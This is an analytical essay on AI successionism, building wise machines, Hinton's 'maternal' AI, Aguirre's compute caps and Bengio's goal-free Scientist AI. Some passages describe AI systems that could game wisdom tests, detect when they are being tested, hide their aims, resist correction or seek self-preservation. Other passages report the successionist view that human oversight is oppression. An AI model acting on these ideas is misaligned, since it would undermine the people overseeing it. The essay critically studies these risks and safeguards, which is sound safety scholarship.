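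Merger differs morally from replacement because a person who chooses to change may still be there afterwards to enjoy the result, while replacement gives the benefits to somebody else. Merger avoids that objection only if the process preserves the person, which is doubtful for an upload that could run while the original was still alive. The choice to merge also has to be free. If employers hired only people with implants, workers would be under much the same pressure to get them as firms are to automate when their rivals do.

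Another researcher at the symposium, who worked for a major AI company, told Samuel that he could accept human extinction because AIs have learned from human text, so the human spirit would in some sense live on. This reasoning applies poorly to the successors Sutton has in mind. Interviewed by Patel in *Richard Sutton*, he dismissed large language models as systems that mimic people, and he expects future AI to learn from its own experience instead. An AI that relied more on its own experience would need to retain less of humanity.

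Torres also distinguishes creating posthumans from replacing humanity with them. On the "coexistence view", people could accept the creation of posthumans without accepting replacement. Torres thinks this implausible, since ordinary people would be useless to posthumans and would use up resources that posthumans wanted. This worry is serious, but it is a prediction about what posthumans would value, and it doesn't show that everyone who hopes for human enhancement favours extinction. Shapiro (2026), in *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*, imagines people who use superintelligence to perfect the human form and prefer to keep it. He once believed in replacement but now thinks it may not be likely.

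### Whether better successors require anyone's extinction

Better minds can exist without replacing the ones already here. The reader who commented on *Alignment and succession* imagines a forest better than any on Earth. He would be delighted if it existed and would let it replace many worse forests, but not all of them, because variety also has value.

Keeping people might take a tiny share of the resources available to machines. The Earth receives only about one part in two billion of the Sun's light, so machines that could collect the rest would lose almost nothing by leaving the planet to its inhabitants.

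This reply works against a successionist who gives even a little weight to variety, gratitude or existing people, but not against a strict maximiser. If machines could produce more happiness than people from the same sunlight, a maximiser would want them to have the Earth's share too, however small. The third premise then requires that people who have done nothing wrong go extinct to achieve an almost imperceptible increase in total happiness, and many readers will take this as a reason to reject the premise.

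Shapiro maintains that Faggella's conclusion requires humanity to be inferior, unworthy and irredeemable, and he asks what authority anyone has to judge this. He adds that calling machines superior does not give them a right to the cosmos. His requirements are probably too strict, since a person can hand over a job to a better candidate without being unworthy of it. But arguments like Dietrich's do have a gap on whether humanity is irredeemable. If people can become wiser and kinder, perhaps with the help of machines, their present faults are a reason to improve rather than to give way to successors.

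### From "will" to "should"

In his abstract, Sutton claims that AI is the inevitable next step and concludes that people should embrace it. The inference fails as it stands. Everyone will die, but it does not follow that death is good or that anyone should hasten it. Shapiro makes the same point when he writes that machines *could* replace people, but that this does not mean they *should* or *will*.

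Inevitability would still affect what people ought to do. If nobody could prevent succession, trying to prevent it would waste effort that might go into making the successors kinder. People could act on that reasoning without approving of succession. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, quotes an employee of a large AI company who expects a benevolent AI to rule over people permanently. It would be a mistake to count him as a successionist, because he called this "not my preferred outcome". He saw no other option once superintelligence exists, and he thought it much better than everyone dying.

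*The Memetics of AI Successionism* suggests that the inference tempts people who work on AI because they may feel a tension between building the technology and fearing what it will do. Believing that replacement would be good is one way to resolve that tension. This may well explain why the view spreads, but it is not evidence that the view is false, because people can be drawn to true beliefs for bad reasons.

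### Consent

Nearly all the people machines would replace have no say in the matter. In *Would the Singularity Foment War?*, Torres (2026) claims that approximately all 8.3 billion people on Earth oppose a takeover by superintelligence or any other digital posthumans. That is an exaggeration, and no worldwide survey supports it, but there is some evidence from the United States. The polling firm Blue Rose Research asked slightly more than 2,000 Americans about Silicon Valley's visions of an AI utopia, and Teslo (2026) reports in *Building an unpopular world* that Americans do not find these visions desirable.

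A successionist might reply that majorities have often been wrong about who deserves moral concern. Sutton's comparison with slavery suggests this argument. If machines can suffer and have aims of their own, their owners' opposition to freeing them should count for little. The philosopher Sven Nyholm, whose argument Chin and colleagues summarise, also argues that self-control is usually good but control over others is not, so some forms of control over AI may be wrong.

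However, freedom is different from ruling others, and people who escaped slavery gained authority over their own lives, not over everyone else's. As Chin and colleagues define control, people could keep it without directly controlling AI systems. People could also avoid the problem by not building machines with claims of their own until they know how to live beside them. If such machines existed, had equal votes and could copy themselves, a few billion copies would outvote humanity, so granting them ordinary political rights could amount to handing them power.

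Faggella defines a worthy successor as one that "you" would gladly prefer, which makes consent part of the test. If "you" means every person, one sincere refusal disqualifies the machine. If "you" means the people who build it, a machine can qualify without the agreement of the rest of humanity.

### Whether anyone can verify worthiness

Nobody can currently establish that a machine is conscious, and a fluent description of its feelings would prove little if it had learned to describe them from people. Its wisdom is also hard to test, because the machine is supposed to understand more than its examiners, who may be unable to tell a profound judgement from a persuasive mistake. A machine whose goal was to succeed humanity would also have reason to pass such tests, just as a system with harmful goals might behave well in training.

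Relying on the machine's own testimony would be circular, like Good's hope of learning from a machine how to control it. People could study its internal workings, give it limited authority and watch what it did over many years, but these methods take time and require people to keep the power to say no. A machine could also pass Faggella's test by changing what people prefer. If it persuaded everyone to admire it, they would "gladly prefer" its rule even if it was unworthy.

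### What steering well would mean

Steering AI development toward wise outcomes requires a standard for judging those outcomes, and the argument that machines ought to succeed humanity proposes a different standard. Outcomes look different depending on whether one cares most about human control, human welfare or the welfare of all minds.

| Outcome | Human control | Human welfare | Welfare of all minds |
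|---|---|---|---|
| People live well and stay in charge | Good | Good | Good, but perhaps far below the best possible |
| People live well under benevolent machines | Bad | Good | Good, and better still if the machines live well |
| People are gone and conscious machines flourish | Bad | Bad | Perhaps the best of all |
| People are gone and the machines feel nothing | Bad | Bad | Bad |

Someone who cares about human welfare can favour handing power to machines without being a successionist. Torres discusses *AI 2040*, a plan by Daniel Kokotajlo and others in which people willingly give all power to trustworthy AIs that create a utopia for them. Its supporters want machines to rule for humanity's benefit, whereas Faggella wants the successor to decide the future of life. Both proposals would give up human control, and someone who values self-government would count that as a loss even in a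 utopia.

A successionist could even see alignment with human wishes as a failure, because it might make a better mind serve a worse one. On this view, slowing development would delay an enormous good, and human oversight might amount to oppression. But successionists have as much reason as anyone to fear careless development, since they too would lose everything if unconscious machines took over, as in the last row of the table.

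Sutton's politics make that danger harder to avoid. NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge* reports that he urged people to "resist the calls for centralised control" of AI, which he thinks comes from fear and invites authoritarian rule. His concern about concentrated power is reasonable. But if no authority can prevent the release of an unworthy machine, machines will compete to inherit the world, and those that spread fastest will have the advantage, whether or not they are conscious, happy or wise. Sutton trusts decentralised cooperation, which would have to be strong enough to stop any single developer from releasing such a machine.

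## The argument that machines can be made wise

People have reason to fear an intelligent but unwise machine whether they keep control of the future or hand it to machines. Making machines wise might greatly reduce the danger, because a wise machine would presumably notice when following its instructions literally would have terrible results. Whether developers can do this depends partly on what wisdom is, and proponents of wise machines disagree about that.

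### Wisdom as a way of handling problems

The most developed account is *Imagining and building wise machines*, by Johnson, Karimi and nine colleagues, including Bengio, which appeared as a preprint in 2024 and in a journal in 2026. The paper defines wisdom by the problems that call for it. Analysis works well when a problem has a correct answer and the information needed to find it is available, but many problems are *intractable*, meaning that they do not yield to analysis. Two values may be incommensurable, with no common scale to measure both. A choice may change what the chooser wants. Nobody may be able to list the possible outcomes, let alone assign probabilities to them, or the situation may lie far outside anyone's experience. Sometimes the best answer is calculable in principle but would take impossibly long to work out, the only one of these difficulties that a faster computer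 directly reduces.

People rely on *object-level strategies*, each of which produces a possible answer. Many are heuristics, rules of thumb that use little information, such as "avoid the worst case". Others are causal stories about how a situation arose and where it may lead, or formal tools such as a doctor's risk score. But these strategies often conflict, as "look before you leap" does with "he who hesitates is lost".

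A wise person therefore also needs *metacognitive strategies*, which manage the object-level ones. They help a person find missing information, choose between conflicting answers and check that the result makes sense. They include intellectual humility (knowing what one does not know), seeking out other people's perspectives, balancing their interests, and judging whether a strategy suits the context. In one of Johnson and colleagues' examples, a world-class cardiologist consults a junior colleague because the colleague knows more about the patient's history.

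This is narrower than metacognition in general. A program that double-checks its arithmetic monitors its own thinking, but it has a right answer to check against. Wisdom requires coordinating several standpoints when nobody can simply mark them right or wrong. It shares much with the holistic thinking that Nisbett and colleagues describe, which attends to context and looks for a middle way, although Johnson and colleagues keep analysis as one tool among others.

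### A dilemma worked through both levels

Suppose a family asks a machine for advice about an 84-year-old woman who lives alone and has fallen twice. Her son wants her to move into a care home, but she wants to stay where she is.

Analysis gets some of the way. Say that a risk score puts her chance of a serious fall in the next year at 30 per cent at home and 15 per cent in care. If H is the harm of a serious fall and L is what she loses by giving up her home, she should move when

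0.15 × H > L,

that is, when L is less than 15 per cent of H. But no measurement fixes the ratio of L to H, because safety and independence have no common scale. Moving may also change how much she cares about either.

At the object level, the machine has several ways to reach an answer. The rule "avoid the worst case" favours the care home. "Let competent adults run their own lives" favours staying, as does "prefer a choice you can reverse", since she could not easily get her house back after selling it. A causal story may lead to a different answer, for example if both falls happened at night, on the stairs, soon after her doctor changed her sleeping pills.

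At the metacognitive level, the machine has to decide how far to trust each of these answers. It should recognise that the risk score is based on thousands of other people and does not account for her pills. It should ask her what she would miss, ask her son what he is afraid of, and ask the doctor about the prescription. It should also consider that she has time to try things, which she would not have if she kept leaving the gas on. The machine might then suggest that she see the doctor about the pills, sleep downstairs, wear an alarm, and review the decision with her son in three months. Last, it should check the result. If it learned that the son needed the money from the house, it would have reason to look again at what he had told it.

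The advice could still be wrong. The machine cannot determine what independence is worth, so it has set that question aside and found several it can investigate. But its advice still rests on a value judgment, because preferring a reversible choice gives extra weight to keeping her options open. Someone who thought a broken hip far worse than an unhappy year could reasonably reject the trial.

### Training and testing for wisdom

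Johnson and colleagues suspect that people learn heuristics mainly through experience, while evolution built most of their metacognitive abilities into the brain. Machines might therefore learn heuristics from experience and from others, but need something more to learn how to manage them. Ordinary training scores a system's outputs, not how it reached them. A system could therefore learn to copy a wise person's decisions and please its human judges for the wrong reasons, then decide badly in a new kind of case.

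The first proposed remedy is to train a model in two steps. It would learn to recognise, for instance, when a case calls for humility, and then learn to behave humbly. Alternatively, trainers could ask for both a strategy and an answer, and reward the model only when both are correct. If present designs cannot learn this way, developers could add checkpoints where the system pauses if its confidence is too low, a separate module that audits its reasoning, or other AI systems that cross-examine it.

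Rewarding the combination works only if a machine reports the strategy it used. Johnson and colleagues themselves cite evidence that language models often give explanations that do not match how they reached their answers. The reward might then produce machines that are good at describing wise reasoning without necessarily using it.

A confidence threshold is also not enough to make a machine wise. IBM's quiz-playing computer Watson, which beat two champions of the television show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, pressed its buzzer only when its confidence in its best answer passed a threshold. Allen and Wallach, in *Wise machines?* (2011), cite an analysis that found Watson was wrong only 10 per cent of the times it tried to buzz. But in a quiz, somebody already knows the answer, mistakes have trivial consequences, and nothing learned from one question helps with the next. Allen and Wallach think wisdom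 also involves knowing when a bit more effort might help, and searching for information outside one's own memory.

Johnson and colleagues would base their tests of machines on tasks that psychologists use to measure wise reasoning in people. A participant reads about a social dilemma and reflects on what should happen next, and raters score the reflections against fixed criteria. Machines would face new and detailed cases, including some about their own conduct, such as whether to carry out an ethically debatable request. Because no test can replace dealing with the real world, Johnson and colleagues want machines to enter it slowly.

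Jeste, Graham and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond artificial intelligence*, propose a test closer to Turing's. An evaluator discusses moral dilemmas by text with a person and a machine, and the machine passes if the evaluator cannot reliably tell which is which. A machine as foolish as the person would therefore pass, while a much wiser one might fail because its answers stood out.

### Other ideas of a wise machine

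Jeste and colleagues, most of whom work in psychiatry, model artificial wisdom on human wisdom, which they treat as a personality trait. Its components include compassion, control of one's emotions, self-reflection, acceptance of uncertainty and the ability to give good advice. Their wise system would learn from its mistakes, treat people with compassion and help them manage their feelings, perhaps as a "wisdom coach" that helps someone see a distressing event differently. They hold that only humans can truly be wise, because wisdom depends on consciousness, will and other things they think machines lack. Machines could still perform wise acts. That may be enough in familiar situations, but if a machine's compassion is only learned behaviour, it is hard to know what the machine would do in a situation its training did not cover.

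In an early proposal, *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) wanted a superintelligence to work out what humanity would wish for if people "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had matured together. This does not require the machine to have a wise character. In one of his examples, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B, so giving him box A would not help him. In a harder case, Fred decides to murder Steve. He says he wants to protect others, but his real motive is hatred. He also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he would be horrified by his decision if the hatred faded. Yudkowsky concludes that Fred's *volition*, as opposed to his decision, does not include the murder.

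Such extrapolation becomes less reliable the further it goes. Yudkowsky speaks of *spread* when a person's future wishes are unpredictable, *muddle* when they contradict one another, and *distance* when they would be hard to explain to the person today. If spread and muddle grow too large, the machine should leave the problem and call a programmer, or shut down, rather than guess.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom calls the general approach *indirect normativity*. People specify a procedure for finding out which values to act on and leave the machine to carry it out, because their own moral views are probably mistaken in ways they cannot yet see. The procedure need not consult human wishes. A machine could try to do whatever is morally right, but Bostrom warns that this might go badly for people, for example if morality required using their matter to produce more pleasure. A strict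 successionist might accept that result.

Zeng, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Super Co-alignment of Human and AI for Sustainable Symbiotic Society*, want machines to care about people of their own accord, with people also overseeing them. Their model is the evolution of morality in mammals, which they think began with care for offspring and spread to mates, kin and groups. A machine would first acquire a sense of itself and of the effects of its actions. It would then learn to infer what others think and feel, and to empathise with them by drawing on its own experience. Zeng and colleagues would start this process while AI is still controllable, much as one teaches a child, and would leave the final decision to people.

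Zeng and colleagues also hold that human values have to change. They expect superintelligent machines to ask for privacy, dignity and continued existence, and they want people and machines to shape a common set of values, a process they call co-alignment. This is hard to reconcile with leaving the final decision to people. If people can reject whatever the machines propose, the values are not really set jointly. If they cannot, a machine that argues much better than they do could change the standard by which they judge it. Zeng and colleagues admit that harmony is not guaranteed and that failure on either side would mean failure overall.

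Fortune (2025) reports that Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks helped make modern AI possible, expects intelligent AI agents to seek survival and control. He therefore wants them to have something like maternal instincts, because the only case he knows of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one is a baby controlling its mother. According to Entrepreneur, he does not know how to give machines such instincts technically.

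A baby controls its mother only in a limited sense. Its crying gets it food, but she decides where it lives and whom it meets, and a good mother overrules it constantly. Most babies grow up, whereas people might remain in the baby's position permanently. If machines cared for people in this way, people would have lost control, however comfortable they were.

### Whether reflection leads to goodness

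These proposals all require a great deal of work from developers. A bolder claim is that machines will become kinder as they become more intelligent, without anyone's help. One argument is that a machine that rewrites itself needs good judgement about what is valuable, because it must be able to tell improvements from mistakes, and that with such judgement it would see that filling the world with paperclips is pointless.

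The reply is the orthogonality thesis. A machine whose goal is to make paperclips can judge each rewrite of itself by how many paperclips would result, and by that standard its goal never looks pointless. A defender of the argument still needs to show that moral truths exist, that enough reflection would reveal them, and that whoever recognises them will act on them. The last claim is especially doubtful, because a machine could understand morality without caring about it.

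Evidence from humans is mixed. Jeste and colleagues report that people with damage to certain brain regions have lost wisdom without losing IQ. Johnson and colleagues cite research in which people who reason more wisely also care more about the common good. This is encouraging, but nearly all of those people presumably had some sympathy for others before they began to reflect. Johnson and colleagues suggest another explanation, that serving the common good is often the best policy even for a selfish person, who has to deal with the same partners again and has a reputation to protect. That incentive would be much weaker for a machine so powerful that it no longer needs human partners.

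Perhaps only a certain kind of self-reflection helps. The ethicist Segerdahl contrasts self-assertive intelligence, which treats every threat as external, with self-examining intelligence, which looks for the cause of failures in itself. He sees the self-assertive kind both in the machines that people fear and in people's plans to enslave them. A machine that examined itself in his sense would probably be much safer, but the effect depends on what the machine counts as a failure, since a swindler who works out why his last fraud failed is also looking for faults in himself.

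*Satori Before Singularity* (Shanahan, 2012) suggests that reflection might instead free a machine from egocentricity. ("Satori" is a Zen Buddhist term for awakening.) Any being that can distinguish how things seem from how they are can come to wonder, as Descartes did, whether everything it perceives is an illusion. People who pursue this thought tend to find certainty only in their own thinking, and therefore tend to picture the self as separate from the world. Shanahan blames this picture for philosophical perplexity and for much of people's anxiety about their own existence. He thinks evolution has made this picture extremely hard for people to give up.

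A machine with no such heritage might manage it more easily. Shanahan imagines a society of AIs that regularly split and merge but stay stable long enough in between for connected thought. These AIs would have little use for the idea of a lasting self, and would more naturally conclude "there is thought" than Descartes's "I think, I am". Shanahan calls a mind that has moved beyond the picture of a separate self *post-reflective*. Such a mind might have no wish to reproduce or modify itself, and Good's intelligence explosion could stop there.

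Shanahan offers this as a possibility, not a prediction. He doesn't claim that a post-reflective mind would be kind, and he allows that powerful and destructive machines might remain at an earlier stage forever. His argument also leaves most of the instrumental convergence thesis unaffected, because the thesis doesn't require a machine to be attached to itself. A mind that no longer saw personal survival as significant might also fail to understand why people take theirs so seriously.

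### The same abilities for good and ill

The abilities that seem to make a machine wise can all serve a dangerous machine too. In the earlier example of the woman who had fallen, a company that runs care homes could have secretly designed the machine to fill its rooms. The machine would still find out what her son feared and what she would miss, but it would use the answers to frighten him and wear her down. It would also identify its weak arguments and leave them out.

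| Ability | Use in a wise machine | Use in a dangerous machine |
|---|---|---|
| Taking other people's perspectives | Learning what each person cares about | Learning what will persuade or frighten each person |
| Intellectual humility | Asking for help when unsure | Waiting until it is strong enough to succeed |
| Imagining how events might unfold | Foreseeing harm | Foreseeing how people might stop it |
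| Fitting conduct to the context | Noticing that a rule does not apply | Noticing that a situation is only a test |
| Self-reflection | Correcting its own mistakes | Hiding what would give its aims away |

Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that the ability to infer what others think helps a machine both to understand people's intentions and to deceive them. One of Johnson and colleagues' examples of wisdom is Ron, a political consultant who imagines that his candidate has lost the election and asks what might have caused it. His planning would be just as wise if the candidate deserved to lose.

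Johnson and colleagues accept that wisdom involves more than metacognition, and note that most accounts of it also include concern for others. On those accounts, the care company's machine is not wise, however skilful it is. But this is only a point about the definition of wisdom. Developers would still have to build machines that have concern for others, which is a large part of the alignment problem.

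Concern without the other abilities would not be enough either. A machine that meant well but could not take the woman's perspective might insist on the care home, certain that it was helping her. Wise metacognition can therefore make a well-meaning machine much better at doing good, but it cannot give a machine good intentions.

### Whose wisdom counts

Johnson and colleagues hope to avoid some of the problem by aligning machines with the right strategies instead of the "right" values. People disagree about values, and locking today's values into machines might prevent moral progress. They suggest, for example, a bias toward inaction, under which a machine doesn't take an action that risks harm according to any one of several conflicting norms.

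This strategy is less neutral than it sounds. If each of ten moral traditions objected to a fifth of the things a machine might do, and their objections were statistically independent, only about 11 per cent (0.8¹⁰) of its options would remain. Inaction can also do harm, as when somebody needs rescuing. Johnson and colleagues say that the machine must manage the rule with metacognition, and they expect institutions such as governments and markets to help reconcile people's values. Someone must still make value judgments about which norms count and when helping matters more than holding back.

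Yudkowsky holds that the programmers deserve no larger vote than anyone else. His first set of rules weighs preferences by their strength and clarity as well as by how many people hold them, so a strong and clear preference of 10 per cent of humanity might counter a weak and muddled preference of 60 per cent. This would protect minorities with deep commitments, but it would also favour fanatics unless further reflection moderated them. The programmers would still have to define what it means to know more or to be the person one wished to be. Yudkowsky hopes that a merely satisfactory definition would be enough, because the machine could use it to extrapolate humanity's volition and derive a better definition from that. He grants that different starting definitions might lead to different final ones, in which case the programmers would have shaped the result.

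### Recognising wisdom greater than one's own

Johnson and colleagues leave open whether AI might become wiser than people and, if so, how people would know. Their human raters might be unable to follow such an AI's reasoning, and people judging a possible successor to humanity would face the same difficulty.

Yudkowsky's idea of distance suggests a partial safeguard. People could wait to act on the machine's advice until they understood it, even if that took years of study. An exception might be a warning to stop, which Yudkowsky thinks should need less support than a recommendation to do something new. People would miss some good advice this way, but they would be less likely to follow a persuasive mistake. However, the safeguard depends on people being able to tell education from manipulation, and a machine that taught them for years would have plenty of time to change their standards.

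### Whether a wise machine would accept correction

Humility gives a machine some reason to let people overrule it. Suppose that its plan is worth 1 if it is good and −5 if it is bad, and that people who reviewed the plan would stop 80 per cent of bad plans but also 20 per cent of good ones. If the machine is 90 per cent sure that its plan is good, going ahead without review has an expected value of

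0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.4.

Letting people decide has an expected value of

0.9 × 0.8 × 1 − 0.1 × 0.2 × 5 = 0.62,

so the machine should let them. If it is 99 per cent sure, going ahead is worth 0.94 and letting people decide only about 0.78. The two are equal when the machine is about 95 per cent sure. Zeng and colleagues describe a line of research, known as assistance games, that likewise keeps a machine uncertain about what people want, so that it has a reason to keep learning from them.

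A wiser machine would often be right to doubt itself less, so self-doubt would give it less reason to accept correction. It might still accept correction for the sake of people's safety. People cannot tell whether a machine's confidence is justified, so they are safer if every powerful machine lets them intervene. A machine that cared enough about their safety, or about their freedom to make their own mistakes, would accept correction even when it was sure it was right. This is probably the best reason to expect a wise machine to be correctable, but it applies only to a machine whose goals are already good.

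Yudkowsky recognised early that a machine with a fixed goal would not let anyone tamper with that goal, so he looked for a goal that people could keep correcting as the machine rewrote itself. Under his proposal, the machine would replace itself or shut down if people's extrapolated volition was against running it. But the machine does the extrapolating, so a mistake in its model of human wishes could also prevent it from noticing that people wanted it to stop.

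By design, Hinton's caring machines would be hard to correct. TechCentral.ie (2026) quotes him as preferring AI mothers to AI assistants because "you can't fire your mother". In Futurism's *Mommy Issues*, he is confident that most such machines would not want to lose the maternal instinct, since they would not want people to die. This would be reassuring if developers got the instinct exactly right the first time, but the machines would also protect a slightly wrong version, such as care so anxious that they never let anyone take a risk. Hinton does not present his idea as a reason to build superintelligence. BetaKit's *AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton says we must convince AI that it's our mother* reports that he has called for a ban on developing it, although he also regards more powerful AI as inevitable.

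Johnson and colleagues concede that trying to build wise AI would be riskier than halting all progress in AI. But they compare it with the status quo, in which capabilities advance rapidly without wise metacognition, and conclude that wise AI "must surely be preferable to folly". It is hard to deny that real wisdom would be preferable, but an attempt to build it may produce only the appearance of wisdom. Allen and Wallach ask whether "faux artificial wisdom" would be worse than the false expertise that machines already display. It could well be, because people would give far more authority to a machine that seemed wise than to one they knew to be foolish.

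## The argument that people can choose what is built and how fast

Johnson and colleagues conceded that halting all progress in AI would be safer than trying to build wise machines, but they did not pursue that option. Others do consider it, though few of them want to stop AI altogether, and most would bar one kind of machine and build others. They argue that building superintelligence requires chips, money, staff and legal permission, all of which people can withhold, and that calling it inevitable obscures the fact that people are deciding to build it.

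### Whether superintelligence is inevitable

O'Sullivan, a lecturer in digital humanities at University College Cork, argues in *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (Noema, December 2025) that claims of inevitability are political rhetoric. When executives say that nobody can stop progress, he takes them to mean "you can't stop us". He notes that forecasts tend to put human-level AI five to twenty years away, which is near enough to justify enormous investment now but far enough off to delay accountability. Investors fund it because it seems near, researchers follow the funding, and governments hold back from regulating because they fear handicapping their own firms. Other approaches to AI lose funding and researchers. If the forecast comes true, that will be partly because people believed it.

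This is a plausible account of how a forecast can help to fulfil itself, but it doesn't show that the forecast is wrong. O'Sullivan says that the promised date has kept slipping since the middle of the last century. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, reports that expert estimates of the time remaining fell from decades to single-digit years within about ten years, which would not happen if the date merely slipped. The charge of self-interest also doesn't fit everyone who gives warnings, since Hinton has called for a ban, which would be unlikely to help a company raise money.

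Showing that people make each decision also doesn't show that any one of them can change the result. If one investor withdraws, another may step in. O'Sullivan's remedies are meant to make it possible to change the result. They include citizens' assemblies with real authority, public or cooperative ownership of computing, a duty on developers to demonstrate safety before release, and international limits on the most dangerous research. He would use these powers first against present harms, such as software that controls warehouse workers' movements, and he thinks talk of superintelligence distracts from those harms. So although he supports some limits on research, his priorities differ from those of people who want to prohibit superintelligence.

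*On Inevitability*, a personal blog post, argues that AI development is too centralized to be inevitable. A small number of people advance the most capable AI, they move between DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and these companies adopt the same methods at about the same time. This is a good argument, since governments can regulate three companies more easily than three thousand. The post's claim that the companies have little political power to resist regulation is less convincing. As Aguirre notes, most AI companies publicly or privately opposed SB 1047, a fairly light Californian safety bill, and the state's governor vetoed it in 2024.

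### What Aguirre would stop, and what he would build

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist, is executive director of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies. He takes the letters of AGI to stand for three properties. A system has high *autonomy* if it can carry out multi-step tasks with little human oversight, high *generality* if it handles a wide range of tasks, including ones it wasn't trained for, and high *intelligence* if it matches human experts at what it does best. A self-driving car is autonomous but narrow. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is intelligent but neither general nor autonomous, and GPT-4 was only general. He thinks a system that combines all three could replace people wholesale, so he wants to prevent the development of such systems and of superintelligence, which he calls closing the "gates" to them.

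His detailed scheme is a ladder:

| The system is strong in | Before training | Before release |
|---|---|---|
| None of the three | Nothing | Nothing |
| One | Nothing | Perhaps a safety case (a documented argument that the risk is acceptable) |
| Two | Registration | An approved safety case and independent audits |
| All three | Government approval of a safety plan | Guaranteed limits on risk, with an off switch nobody can remove |
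| Anything above the computing caps | Prohibited | Prohibited |

The ladder is milder than the essay's title suggests. Only the bottom row is an outright ban, and a developer could build AGI below the caps after giving guarantees. Aguirre thinks present methods cannot supply such guarantees, so the fourth row would act as a ban only as long as regulators insisted on them.

The caps limit computing because it is much easier to count than intelligence. Aguirre would allow at most 10²⁷ FLOP for training a system and 10²⁰ FLOP a second for running it, where a FLOP is a single step of arithmetic. Developers would have to report systems above 10²⁵ FLOP or 10¹⁸ FLOP a second. About 1,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips run at 10¹⁸ FLOP a second. They would reach the reporting threshold for training in

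10²⁵ / 10¹⁸ = 10⁷ seconds,

or nearly four months, but they would need about 32 years to reach the cap. A cluster a hundred times as large could reach it in four months. When Aguirre wrote, no system had used that much. The count also includes any larger model that helped to train a smaller one, so a developer could not slip under the cap by copying a giant's abilities into a small successor.

Enforcement would rely on the small number of companies in the supply chain for advanced chips. One firm, ASML, makes the machines that etch the chips, and another, TSMC, makes the vast majority of the chips themselves. Manufacturers could build in a licence that runs out unless a regulator renews it, or a list of the other chips that each chip may connect to. A regulator could also check where a chip is by timing its replies. Since no signal travels faster than light, a chip that replies within a thousandth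 of a second is at most about 150 kilometres away. Aguirre proposes that the United States first pause the largest training runs, then license computing at home, and then negotiate with China and others to set up an agency modelled on the one that inspects nuclear programmes.

He would also make the developers of AGI strictly liable, meaning they would pay for harm even if nobody proved negligence. Executives could face criminal penalties in the worst cases. Developers of weak, narrow or passive systems could claim exemption, so a company would have a financial reason to leave out one of the three properties. Strict liability could take effect sooner than detailed regulation, which needs an agency and standards.

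The caps would weaken with time, as Aguirre admits. He cites a study in which the computing needed for a given result in image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. At that rate, a system that takes 10²⁷ FLOP today would take about 10²⁵ in five years, and regulators would have to cut the cap a hundredfold to keep it out. If algorithms improve threefold each year, the recent rate that Cunningham and colleagues give, regulators would have to make that cut in little more than four years. The caps are therefore a way to delay such systems, and Aguirre defends them on that basis.

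In the meantime, Aguirre would build "Tool AI", which has at most two of the three properties or combines limited parts under human supervision. AlphaFold used about a hundred-thousandth of GPT-4's computing, so a lot of useful science could be done well within the caps. He accepts that some cures would come later, which would harm people who are ill now. He also accepts that the three properties are hard to keep apart, since a very general and intelligent system may be easy to make autonomous, for instance by letting it act on its own answers. He suggests training systems that plan poorly or that avoid questions about what to do.

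He accepts that people may one day decide that machines would run the world better and hand them control, but he writes that humanity as a whole should make that decision deliberately.

### Bengio's machine without goals

Yoshua Bengio has proposed a system that is general and intelligent but not autonomous. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) traces the danger to agency, the pursuit of goals by acting on the world. Systems that learn to imitate people may pick up human drives such as self-preservation, and rewarding them for results may strengthen those drives. The proposed system, "Scientist AI", would produce theories to explain its data and would answer questions with probabilities. It could help scientists, check the actions of other AI systems, and assist research into building more intelligent machines safely. A machine with no goals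 has no reason to seek power, so instrumental convergence does not apply to it.

In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) describe how one might train the system's central component, the Predictor. The first step is to label the data. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of a company that declares its product safe. The training data would record that the company said so, and leave the Predictor to estimate whether the claim is true. The second step is to train the Predictor only on how well it explains a fixed body of data, and never on what happens after somebody uses its answers. The Predictor would then have no incentive to give answers that bring about a rewarded result, as a system rewarded for consequences might learn to do.

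Separate code would take any actions, subject to a guardrail. *AI Safety* describes an agent that proposes to install a software patch. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the Predictor estimates a 2 per cent chance of a serious breach if the agent installs the patch and a 0.1 per cent chance if it does nothing. The odds of harm are then 0.02/0.98 with the patch and 0.001/0.999 without it, or about twenty times as high with the patch. If the guardrail allows the odds to rise no more than threefold, it blocks the patch.

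Bengio and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, training is very unlikely to produce a dangerous Predictor. They argue that serious harm would require the Predictor to understate danger consistently across many questions, and that training never pushes it to do so. Suppose that disaster requires it to make the same kind of mistake on ten questions, each with a probability of 10 per cent. The chance of all ten mistakes is one in ten billion if they are independent, but 10 per cent if one hidden flaw causes them all. The proof therefore depends on the assumption that nothing in training links the mistakes, which experiments have not yet tested on a powerful system. Bengio and colleagues also specify what a method for labelling the data must achieve, but do not yet have a finished method.

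LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), a statement from the nonprofit where Bengio directs research, adds that the argument does not cover misuse, honest mistakes, or larger agents that people build on top of the Predictor. Even so, Goldman (2026) reports that by January the research had already improved Bengio's outlook "by a big margin."

If the design works, it weakens the excuse that useful AI has to be dangerous, but developers could still choose not to use it. Companies want agents because agents carry out tasks, and the 2025 paper mentions people who might deliberately release a self-preserving AI, some because they would like machines to replace humanity. Bengio's proposal therefore needs to be combined with something like Aguirre's rules.

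### The call for a prohibition

On 22 October 2025 (Bloomberg Government, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025), the Future of Life Institute launched a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and the public strongly supports the attempt. Bengio was among the first to sign. Hinton also signed, as did the political strategist Steve Bannon, the former US national security adviser Susan Rice and five Nobel laureates. The Center for AI Safety later counted more than 50,000 signatures. Stuart Russell, who also signed, said the statement was only a demand for adequate safety measures, not a ban in the usual sense.

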